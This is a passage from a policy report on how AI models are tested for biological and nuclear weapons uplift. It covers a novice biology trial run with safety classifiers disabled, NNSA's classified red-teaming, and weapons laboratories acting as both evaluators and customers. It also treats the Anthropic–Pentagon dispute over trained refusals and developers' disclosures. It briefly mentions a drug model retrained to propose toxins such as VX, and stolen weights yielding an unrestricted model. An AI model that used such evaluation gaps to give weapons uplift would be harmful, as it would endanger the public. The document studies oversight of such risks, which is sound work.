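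Much laboratory skill is tacit, which helps explain what biologists test. A person can practise such a skill on harmless organisms, so a study can measure whether AI improves the skill without producing anything dangerous, and publishing the success rate does not teach anyone the technique. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also says that AI makes biological information easier for non-experts to get but that limited hands-on skill still holds them back. It calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed.

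### The 2026 novice trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published experiment of this kind, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models.

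Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that participants could not combine their results into something hazardous. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

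The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks: cells, DNA and virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

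Both the researchers and the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. They had also overestimated how many novices would succeed without it, which weakened the trial. The researchers calculate that they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent. The estimated ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

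Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 85 per cent.

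Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit was modest, which seems fair for those people and those models. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The trial is much weaker evidence about today's risk. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. A trained scientist might gain more than a novice, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable. The models were more than a year old by October 2026, and no trial of similar size with newer ones appears to have been published.

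Readers can make these criticisms because the researchers published the necessary information. They registered the trial before it started and released their analysis code. They also disclosed that they had lowered the success threshold for the virus task after the laboratory work ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. NNSA may have made similar adjustments for equally good reasons, but outsiders cannot know.

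Even here, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks before authorising publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies whose models were tested. There is no sign that the Forum influenced the decision. But if boards like this approve reassuring results more readily than alarming ones, published research on biological risk will look more reassuring than it should.

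### Whether a nuclear counterpart could be run or published

A laboratory could run a nuclear version of the trial if the participants had security clearances. Livermore did something like this in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment, though with three physicists and no comparison group. A trial the size of Hong's would need about 150 cleared novices. Every workable weapon design in their notebooks would be Restricted Data. Their search histories might be too, since DOE still withholds the list of public sources that the Livermore physicists read.

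Publishing a similar study of nuclear weapon design would be harder, because the success rate of the group without AI would be enough to show how far the open literature takes a beginner. Hong and colleagues also published where participants got stuck and which requests the models answered badly. Such details help developers and other researchers in biology, but in weapon design they would be a guide to the difficult parts.

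The laboratory could instead use harmless stand-ins, as biologists do. Frank, who introduced the Nth Country briefings, thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive connects his remark with tacit skills in engineering and electronics. Researchers could use ordinary tasks to test whether AI helps people learn such skills faster, and publish everything. A good result would be harder to interpret than in biology, because growing a harmless virus uses many of the same techniques as growing a dangerous one, while a novice who learns precision machining is still a long way from building a bomb. If weapon specialists chose tasks closer to the real problem, officials might well treat the choice as sensitive, as they would a list of test questions.

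Publishing only part of a result makes claims about it hard to check. Many people cite the Nth Country Experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design, but the historian Wellerstein (2012) objects in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the released text does not show whether the design would have worked. The surviving fragments of the official critique suggest that the physicists were too confident about the design's yield. Frank's claim of success does not settle the matter while the details behind it remain secret. By contrast, readers can check exaggerated claims about Hong's trial against the published paper.

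### The roadmap for classified biological tests

The American government also planned to test biological risk in secret, beginning with a 2024 agreement between the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Commerce Department. DOE planned to tell cleared Commerce staff about "classified outcomes and conclusions" where necessary (Department of Energy, 2024). *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that DOE also intended to share classified cloud systems for testing where appropriate.

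NSM-25 added deadlines. By 22 May 2025, DOE, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute were to write a roadmap for classified evaluations, covering their scope, scale and priority, the protection of sensitive information, and safeguards against misinterpretation. By 21 July 2025, DOE was to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run them. Homeland Security was to advise on which tests were feasible and help interpret the results. The tests would be classified, but the plan was public, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) listed all of it within two weeks of the memorandum's release.

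As of October 2026, neither the roadmap nor any result from the pilot appears to be public. Officials may still have completed both, since the roadmap was for the President's national security adviser and the deadlines fell while NSM-25 was in force. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, together with its "associated guidance", which could well include a finished roadmap. The public text of NSPM-11 neither orders a replacement nor mentions biological risk, though its classified annex might.

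It is also unclear whether the government now runs classified biological tests. CAISI's agreements with developers allow classified testing, though the NIST announcement of May 2026 did not say for which risks. Cleared biologists with a suitable computer could have run such a test without telling anyone. No agency seems to have confirmed doing so, whereas NNSA officials talked to reporters about their nuclear tests. If the treaty is the reason for the silence, it is a poor one, because a secret test that later became public would look more suspicious than an announced one.

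### Whether the line is in the right place

Some biological testing may be too open. Materials are easier to get than in the nuclear field, and a malicious user can learn from a published list of models' failures what other help to find. Anyone can also repeat a published test on the next model and learn when it has become useful. R&D World quotes a 2023 congressional report on a similar problem in chemistry. Researchers retrained a drug-development model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They published the finding as a warning, but readers also learned from it that the method worked.

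The best defence of open testing is that it can be harmless if researchers choose their tasks carefully, as Hong and colleagues did. Classifying the work would also exclude many of the people best placed to find mistakes in it, and would do little to protect knowledge already in textbooks. This defence is much stronger for trials of ordinary skills than for a test that shows a model inventing something new and dangerous. Researchers who found that would have good reason to tell the developer and the government first, and the classified route that NSM-25 planned would then be useful.

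Critics of nuclear secrecy can argue that it stems more from a 1946 law than from any assessment of AI. Congress defined a whole subject as secret when only the United States had the bomb, and the definition has hardly changed. The physical obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, taken alone, also suggest that nuclear knowledge needs less protection than biological knowledge, which the law mostly doesn't restrict.

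That criticism is persuasive about how much is kept secret, but not about the secrecy of weapon designs. DOE already treats much of the original subject as open, and even the National Security Archive, which has appealed against DOE's deletions, does not object to special protection for weapon design. Officials could protect the designs and still name the models they tested, describe their methods in general terms and publish trials of ordinary engineering skill. The Atomic Energy Act does not appear to prevent any of that.

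## Weapons laboratories as evaluators and users

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia employ the specialists who can judge a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Since 2025, these laboratories have also been customers of the companies whose models need judging. The laboratories use commercial AI for research, including some weapons research, and NNSA's leaders want them to use more of it.

### What the laboratories use

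Los Alamos and OpenAI agreed to install OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on a supercomputer called Venado. ExecutiveGov reported that researchers used Venado in its first year to study subjects such as materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network early in 2025. On 28 August NNSA (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Venado was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories share it.

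ExecutiveGov says newer work on Venado includes plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats. An article republished by Sarkari Forms concludes that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data, which the announcements do not quite support. Such data may well be on Venado's network, but a model receives only what users or their software give it.

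Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it was making Claude available to the whole Livermore laboratory. It said Claude would help with research in nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science. Livermore bought Claude for Enterprise, an ordinary business subscription, so staff presumably use it for unclassified work. The Axios list of agencies using Claude also includes Lawrence Berkeley, a DOE laboratory that does not design weapons.

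OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-documented suppliers, though not necessarily the only ones. In February 2025 DOE held a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", at which scientists from several national laboratories tried frontier models, including the newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic wrote that the scientists would "evaluate" the models on scientific research and national security applications. This seems to have meant testing how useful the models were for the scientists' own work, whereas NNSA's red teaming tests whether they could help someone build a bomb.

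The Genesis Mission, which DOE leads, made this use of AI a national programme. DOE announced $320 million in funding for it, according to an article on Sarkari Forms. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, by NNSA administrator Williams (2026), describes the mission as a web of supercomputers that will apply AI to the government's classified data. The nuclear stockpile is one of its priorities. Williams expects the mission to improve warhead designs, discover materials and speed up production.

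Its first tangible product, according to NNSA (2026), was Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle announced on 24 June 2026. The vehicle measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Laboratory researchers designed, built and tested it between October 2025 and March 2026, and NNSA scientists dropped it from 32,000 feet in two flight tests in May, Aerospace Testing International reported. The researchers used Venado and Livermore's El Capitan, and printed the final prototype in a heat-resistant alloy. 3Dnatives (2026) reports that AI tools helped to design the internal shape and structure, improve resistance to heat and stress, and place components such as sensors.

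In Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, Deborah Frincke, a deputy director there, says the laboratories are producing the test vehicles "in weeks, at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods". The "weeks" must refer to making further copies, since the whole project took about five months. It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI and how much from 3D printing. Aires Tide is fairly good evidence that a commercial model can help experienced weapons engineers with difficult mechanical design, but poor evidence about warheads, because a vehicle that carries instruments does not have to produce a nuclear explosion.

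### The conflict of interest

The laboratories rely on products made by the companies whose models they help to test. They also want those products to be good at weapons work, which is the danger they test for. And they answer to an agency whose head wants to adopt AI quickly. The testers therefore have reasons to be lenient. They might choose easier questions, give a borderline model the benefit of the doubt, or delay reporting a problem that would embarrass a supplier. They could do any of this without bad faith, and there is no public evidence that it has happened.

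There is strong evidence that NNSA is in a hurry. Williams wrote in September 2026 that his "foremost responsibility" was to accelerate the modernisation of the stockpile and the industry behind it. At Amazon's conference in June, FedScoop reported, he said that companies were moving fastest on AI and that agencies had to keep up with them. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace — set the terms," he said. He was talking about avoiding technology purchases that take five to seven years, but he is also responsible for the staff who may have to tell a company that its model is dangerous. His superiors are in a hurry too, since NSPM-11 presses all the national security agencies to adopt AI.

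Laboratories depend less on any one supplier than on the industry as a whole. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June 2026 that his department had completed about two-thirds of its move from Anthropic to competitors, including OpenAI and Google, with little disruption, according to MeriTalk. He had an obvious reason to make the move sound easy. But if the armed forces can change suppliers within a year, a laboratory probably can too, so it would be more tempted to be lenient toward the industry in general than toward a particular company.

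NNSA can want a capable model for its laboratories and a less capable one for the public. It has good reason to keep help with warheads to itself, and blocking an answer on Anthropic's public website does not affect a physicist at Los Alamos. NNSA's roles as tester and customer conflict only over remedies that would affect both the laboratories and the public, such as delaying a new model or removing nuclear physics from its training data. A tester who was also a customer would prefer a filter on the public service, which leaves the model unchanged. The classifier that NNSA and Anthropic built is such a filter. There were good independent reasons to build it, so the choice does not show bias, although a biased tester would have made the same one.

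### Expertise and separate offices

One reply is that users make better testers. Engineers who spent five months on Aires Tide presumably learned which tasks the model did well, which mistakes it kept making and how to phrase a request. A red team with a few days to test an unfamiliar model could easily underestimate what a patient user would get from it. The engineers' experience helps only if they share it with the testers, and an engineer with a deadline has little reason to write it down.

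Another defense of laboratories testing the AI models they use is that nobody else has the expertise, which is true of warhead design but much less true of dirty bombs. Even for warheads, a laboratory need not test the products it relies on. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapon designs, and they could divide the AI models so that neither tested those of its own main supplier, although the two laboratories would still share an employer.

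The argument would also be considerably weaker if separate offices handled testing and adoption, as seems to be the case at NNSA headquarters. Wendin Smith, who spoke for NNSA about the Claude tests in 2024, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, while Aires Tide and the supercomputers serve the stockpile side of the agency. But both sides report to the administrator, who asked Congress for more than eleven times as much for the stockpile as for non-proliferation and counterterrorism in 2027. Both also draw on the same three laboratories, where a specialist who judges a model's answers about warheads may well work near someone using a model to design warhead parts. Public statements by NNSA officials do not settle whether the same people do both jobs.

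Congress once rejected a similar arrangement. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The comparison is imperfect because the old Commission could refuse a reactor a licence, while NNSA cannot stop anyone from releasing a model. NNSA therefore has less power to abuse, but the public also has less protection if it keeps quiet about what it finds.

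### A public model and an internal one

Much of the confusion about the laboratories' double role as evaluators and users comes from treating two versions of a model as one product. The version inside a weapons laboratory should help the staff whose job is to design nuclear weapons, but the public version should not help anyone design one.

In his article, Williams described the internal version used for Aires Tide as a commercial frontier model, which he did not name, licensed to the laboratories with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". It runs on classified computers with no connection to outside networks, so only the government sees its output. OpenAI is a likely supplier because its models were already running on Venado, but Williams's description alone does not rule out Anthropic.

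He used this to reassure readers that nobody can "simply command AI to design a nuclear weapon or delivery vehicle" and get something useful. But the special configuration and closed network show only that the public cannot reach the laboratories' version. The public version may have been trained on much the same material and may differ mainly in its refusals.

Suppose the biscuit company's bakers use an AI model to improve the secret recipe, while its security staff check whether the model's public version gives the recipe away. If the bakers notice that the model works out the dough's resting time from an oven manual, the security staff should worry, because anyone can buy the manual. If the model manages this only after reading the company's own recipe book, the security staff have learned much less about the public version.

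If a model used inside a weapons laboratory solves a weapon problem from its training alone, the public version probably has the same ability even though it refuses such requests, and someone who stole the weights could use it. If the model succeeds only with classified documents or the laboratory's simulation codes, an amateur gains little, but a state with a weapons programme might still benefit because it has documents and codes of its own. A laboratory could tell these cases apart by giving the model the same problem with and without the classified material, which would add little to its ordinary work.

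A user's failed attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one, because giving up after an hour does not show that the model lacks the ability. The laboratory's copy may also be older than the public model.

Findings about the public model also matter to the laboratories as users. If red teamers find that it gives plausible but false answers about warheads, that is good for non-proliferation but a reason for weapons engineers not to rely on it. If they find that it refuses questions about ordinary reactor physics, laboratory staff using a business version will meet the same refusals. A tester who reports both kinds of problem could be asking the developer to make the model both more and less helpful, so the developer needs to know which version each request is about.

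### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, whose models the government both tested and bought, refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Salem, the Washington Post reported that the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

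On 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued on 26 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She made the injunction permanent on 27 August. The statute before her concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith does not fit that description. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment.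 According to MeriTalk, she pointed out that the government had kept discussing a possible collaboration over Anthropic's Mythos model, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that no bad motive was necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions.

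Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Both rulings were in force in late November 2026, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but could not rely on the designation that Lin struck down.

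### The effect on Anthropic's work with DOE

Besides reviewing its contracts in the spring, DOE was one of eight agencies outside the Pentagon, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk. Judge Lin ruled for the company on all eight orders. In her judgment, she called the broad measures against the company "illegal and baseless" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

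Her March injunction took effect after seven days, so Trump's order was enforceable for only about five weeks. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary. DOE posted the injunction on its website. Trump's order is therefore weaker evidence that NNSA stopped testing Claude than it appeared to be in February.

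DOE could resume using Claude but did not have to. Lin restored the situation that existed before the order, and agencies could still lawfully choose another supplier. It is unclear whether Livermore's staff lost access to Claude in the spring, or whether they had access in November.

The Washington ruling does not cover NNSA directly, because NNSA is part of DOE, not the Pentagon. It could still affect the laboratories, because private contractors run them and they do some work for the armed forces. The Pentagon may forbid its contractors to use Claude on such projects, and a laboratory might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of only some offices.

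Michael also complained on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms say "you can't use it for weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If so, it is unclear what nuclear deterrence work Livermore was allowed to do with Claude. Deterrence research includes much besides weapon design, and Anthropic might have agreed separate terms with the laboratory. Michael is also an opponent in the lawsuit, and most accounts of the dispute mention only surveillance and autonomous weapons.

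### An evaluator that belongs to a powerful customer

The dispute is evidence that a quarrel about something else can disrupt an evaluator's work, a different danger from the usual worry that a customer will be too lenient with its supplier. Trump's order applied to DOE as much as to the armed forces, with no published exception for the nuclear tests. On 27 February the best-known arrangement for measuring nuclear risk was suddenly in doubt, although the risk itself had not changed.

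A company in this position may also hesitate to argue with its evaluator. If NNSA told a developer that its model had revealed a secret, and the developer thought the test was flawed, it would have to contradict a part of the government that could stop buying from it, without being able to see the evidence. Anthropic won in California partly because Hegseth and Trump had explained themselves on social media. A classified test result would give a judge much less to examine.

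None of this shows that NNSA's testers would change a result to suit the Pentagon, and neither court considered the nuclear tests. Both judgments show that an official finding of "supply-chain risk" can concern a company's safety without concerning what its model knows. Lin concluded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands.

The Washington ruling may matter most for safeguards. A developer can train its public model to refuse questions about warheads, but the court has held that restrictions trained into a model can make the developer a supply-chain risk to a customer that wants the restricted functions. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that companies cannot promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain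 risk designation".

That is probably too broad for nuclear refusals, which the government wants in the public product. A developer could satisfy both customers by leaving the model itself unrestricted and putting removable filters around it, as the laboratories' specially configured guardrails suggest. The government would then get its internal version easily, but a thief who copied the weights would get an unrestricted model just as easily.

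## What the public is told about the results

Outsiders cannot watch NNSA's tests, so they learn about the results from company documents and a few official remarks. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing its tests and safeguards. Most large developers also have a safety framework that sets thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Many of these documents group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN.

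### What developers say

The minimum a developer can disclose is that a test took place. Anthropic disclosed this in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, writing that it ran no nuclear tests itself and relied on NNSA.

Some developers have described tests of models they later released. OpenAI reported that nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects had questioned a version of its o1 model not trained to refuse dangerous requests. A senior member of its national security team recruited the specialists, who first studied the company's definitions of low, medium, high and critical risk. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so it presumably found the risk acceptable. OpenAI ran the test itself, which suggests that the specialists used only unclassified information. No developer appears to have said that NNSA approved a release.

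A developer may also state how worried it is. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic wrote that its models were "significantly far away" from a CBRN threshold called ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Read literally, the threshold covers nuclear weapons. But the supporting tests Anthropic described were biological, and it wrote that it focused mainly on biological risks. Readers cannot tell whether NNSA's findings influenced the judgement.

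The abbreviation "CBRN" causes the same confusion when outsiders compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the advocacy group's safety scorecard, credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with "CBRN" tests in a row headed "Bio + Chem". The Anthropic tests listed there are all biological. A claim that a company tests for CBRN risk is therefore weak evidence that it tests for nuclear risk.

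Numbers are the rarest kind of disclosure. Anthropic's only published percentages on nuclear risk measure its classifier, not what Claude knows. The Claude 4 card reports biological results in much more detail. In one experiment, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, those with Sonnet 4 42 per cent and those with Opus 4 63 per cent. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 had multiplied the score by 2.53. It had decided beforehand that a multiple of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Because Opus 4 came so close to 2.8, Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards. A critic can object that the groups were small or that 2.8 is too high, but the nuclear paragraph gives no comparable details to criticise.

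Other documents have no visible discussion of nuclear risk. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has headings for chemical and biological evaluations but none for nuclear or radiological ones, though the 193-page document could mention them elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, had a heading for its conclusions on all CBRN risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released in September, opens with the seven points OpenAI considered most important about the safety of the launch. None concerns nuclear weapons, but that does not show whether anybody tested the model's nuclear knowledge.

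### A system-card statement in detail

Anthropic's paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk in the Claude 4 system card is unusually frank for such a document, but readers can easily infer more from it than Anthropic wrote.

| Words in the card | What they assert | What a reader might infer | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not run internal evaluations" | Anthropic does no nuclear testing of its own | NNSA covers the whole subject | Whether NNSA also tests for help with ordinary engineering |
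| NNSA is a partner "to evaluate our AI models" | A formal partnership has existed since February 2024 | NNSA tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Which models NNSA tested, when, and with or without their refusals |
| "We do not publish the results" | Results exist | Anthropic has seen them and was satisfied | Whether any result was alarming |
| NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" | Anthropic receives a summary | The summary was good enough to justify release | What the metrics measure, and whether they arrived before release |

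The inference about Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is the easiest to make because the paragraph appears in a document about those two models. But Anthropic may well have meant the paragraph as a general description of the partnership. To test a model, NNSA needed a copy of it inside a classified environment, and the card does not mention such a copy of either model.

The last two rows of the table seem to conflict. Saying that a company does not publish results suggests that it has them, but Anthropic then explains that it receives only a summary. Both statements can be true if "results" means the metrics, or if NNSA holds results that Anthropic has never seen. In the second case, Anthropic's decision not to publish has little effect, because it could not publish the full findings anyway.

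"Metrics" is the most informative word in the paragraph because it implies that NNSA gives Anthropic a measurement as well as advice. The measurement might be a pass or fail, a rating on a scale, or a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic could perhaps publish which kind it receives without revealing the result.

Anthropic has also given different start dates for the partnership, February 2024 in the card and April elsewhere. The partners may have signed an agreement in February and begun questioning Claude in April.

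Anthropic wrote in the same card that it shares its "complete assessment" with its outside testers, including the thresholds and results that it withholds from the public. The nuclear part of that assessment, however, can contain only what NNSA has told the company.

### Where nuclear risk went in the thresholds

Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the new thresholds in the same way.

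The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and another at the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic does not explain there why it left out nuclear weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says the company ranks threats partly by expected damage, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Fissile material is hard to get, so Anthropic may have decided that the probability of nuclear harm was too low. That would be a defensible reason, but the company has not clearly given it.

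Nuclear weapons could still fall under a different threshold in the July policy, for AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic gives weapons development as an example, which would plausibly include a state's warhead programme. For now, though, Anthropic plans to test this threshold only on AI research.

The more direct successor is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulation. It covers radiological and nuclear threats alongside chemical, biological and cyber ones and describes a tiered system for evaluating each. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) also lists nuclear risks among the framework's subjects. A reader who knows only the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls its voluntary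 policy, could wrongly conclude that Anthropic has stopped considering nuclear risk.

The move reduced disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but has promised to cover only the threats in its voluntary policy. The February report has sections on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research, but none on nuclear weapons. One appendix is blacked out for public safety, but nothing indicates that it concerns nuclear risk.

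OpenAI had already made a similar change. Its specialists judged o1 against CBRN thresholds in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It put nuclear and radiological risk in a separate list of research categories "for further work".

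| Developer and document | Treatment of nuclear risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | No weapons threshold that names it |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Covered, with a tiered evaluation system |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A research category, not a tracked one |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Part of a combined CBRN category of misuse |
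| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Thresholds for chemical, biological and cyber risks only |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Apparently covered only by general references to weapons of mass destruction |

Google DeepMind's category explicitly includes nuclear weapons, but the company does not have to test for each kind of weapon in a combined category. Developers revise these documents often, so those from 2025 may be out of date.

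### What NNSA and DOE have published

NNSA and DOE officials have called the testing a national security imperative, claimed the lead role in the government, and warned in a budget request that AI could help proliferators, but these statements include no test results for any model. NNSA is not known to have released an unclassified summary of any AI test. A committee hearing or a detailed budget justification might reveal more, because Congress can ask about the results of work it funds.

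The most likely source of a public account of the results was the yearly assessment that Biden ordered in NSM-25. It was for the President, and the public part of the memorandum did not require a version that others could read. No such version appears to have been released. At most one assessment came due, because Trump rescinded the memorandum before the second deadline.

The government sometimes publishes evaluations of named models. In September 2025 CAISI released a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, covering areas such as software skills and resistance to jailbreaks. NNSA does not appear to have published even a list of the models it has tested.

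### Disclosure laws and classified results

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model will give expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The state can fine developers for not following their frameworks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

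A developer may remove information from these documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, but it must describe what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This works well for a trade secret in the company's own files, but not for NNSA's findings, because the company never had them and so has nothing to remove, describe or keep. The Act does not require NNSA to give a developer anything, and a state could hardly impose such a duty on a federal agency. A company that did receive a classified finding could keep it only in an approved facility.

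SB 53 also excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form. In biology, a developer can check this by searching the literature. But if a model gave a warhead detail, a developer without a clearance could not tell whether it had merely repeated a public claim or had picked the correct one from several.

The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that has seen only NNSA's summary would take some legal risk by saying that its model posed little nuclear danger. Reporting only that NNSA had tested the model would be safer, so the law could encourage developers to make the least informative kind of statement.

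The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has written that the safety frameworks required by the code include assessment of CBRN risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a duty under the code to establish "clear and measurable thresholds" for each serious risk, using evidence that includes evaluations. A company could write a measurable threshold for nuclear knowledge, but it might struggle to show that its model was below that threshold if it received only high-level metrics.

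Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a fuller report than they give the public. They may leave out anything that national security law bars them from sharing. For an American company, that includes Restricted Data, which it cannot lawfully show to European officials without the American government's permission. The AI Office can therefore learn that information was withheld and why, but it cannot obtain the information itself.

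New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let officials ask to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The Atomic Energy Act would require redactions if the protocol contained Restricted Data. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, which creates the same difficulty with findings that the company does not hold.

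An audit goes further than disclosure because somebody outside the company checks its claims. An Illinois bill from 2025, HB 3506, proposed yearly audits of large developers by outside firms. An auditor without a clearance could check that the developer had sent NNSA the right version of a model, received a reply before release and acted on the advice, but not whether the specialists had asked sensible questions or judged the answers correctly. A clearance alone would not be enough, because NNSA would also have to agree that the auditor needed to see the results.

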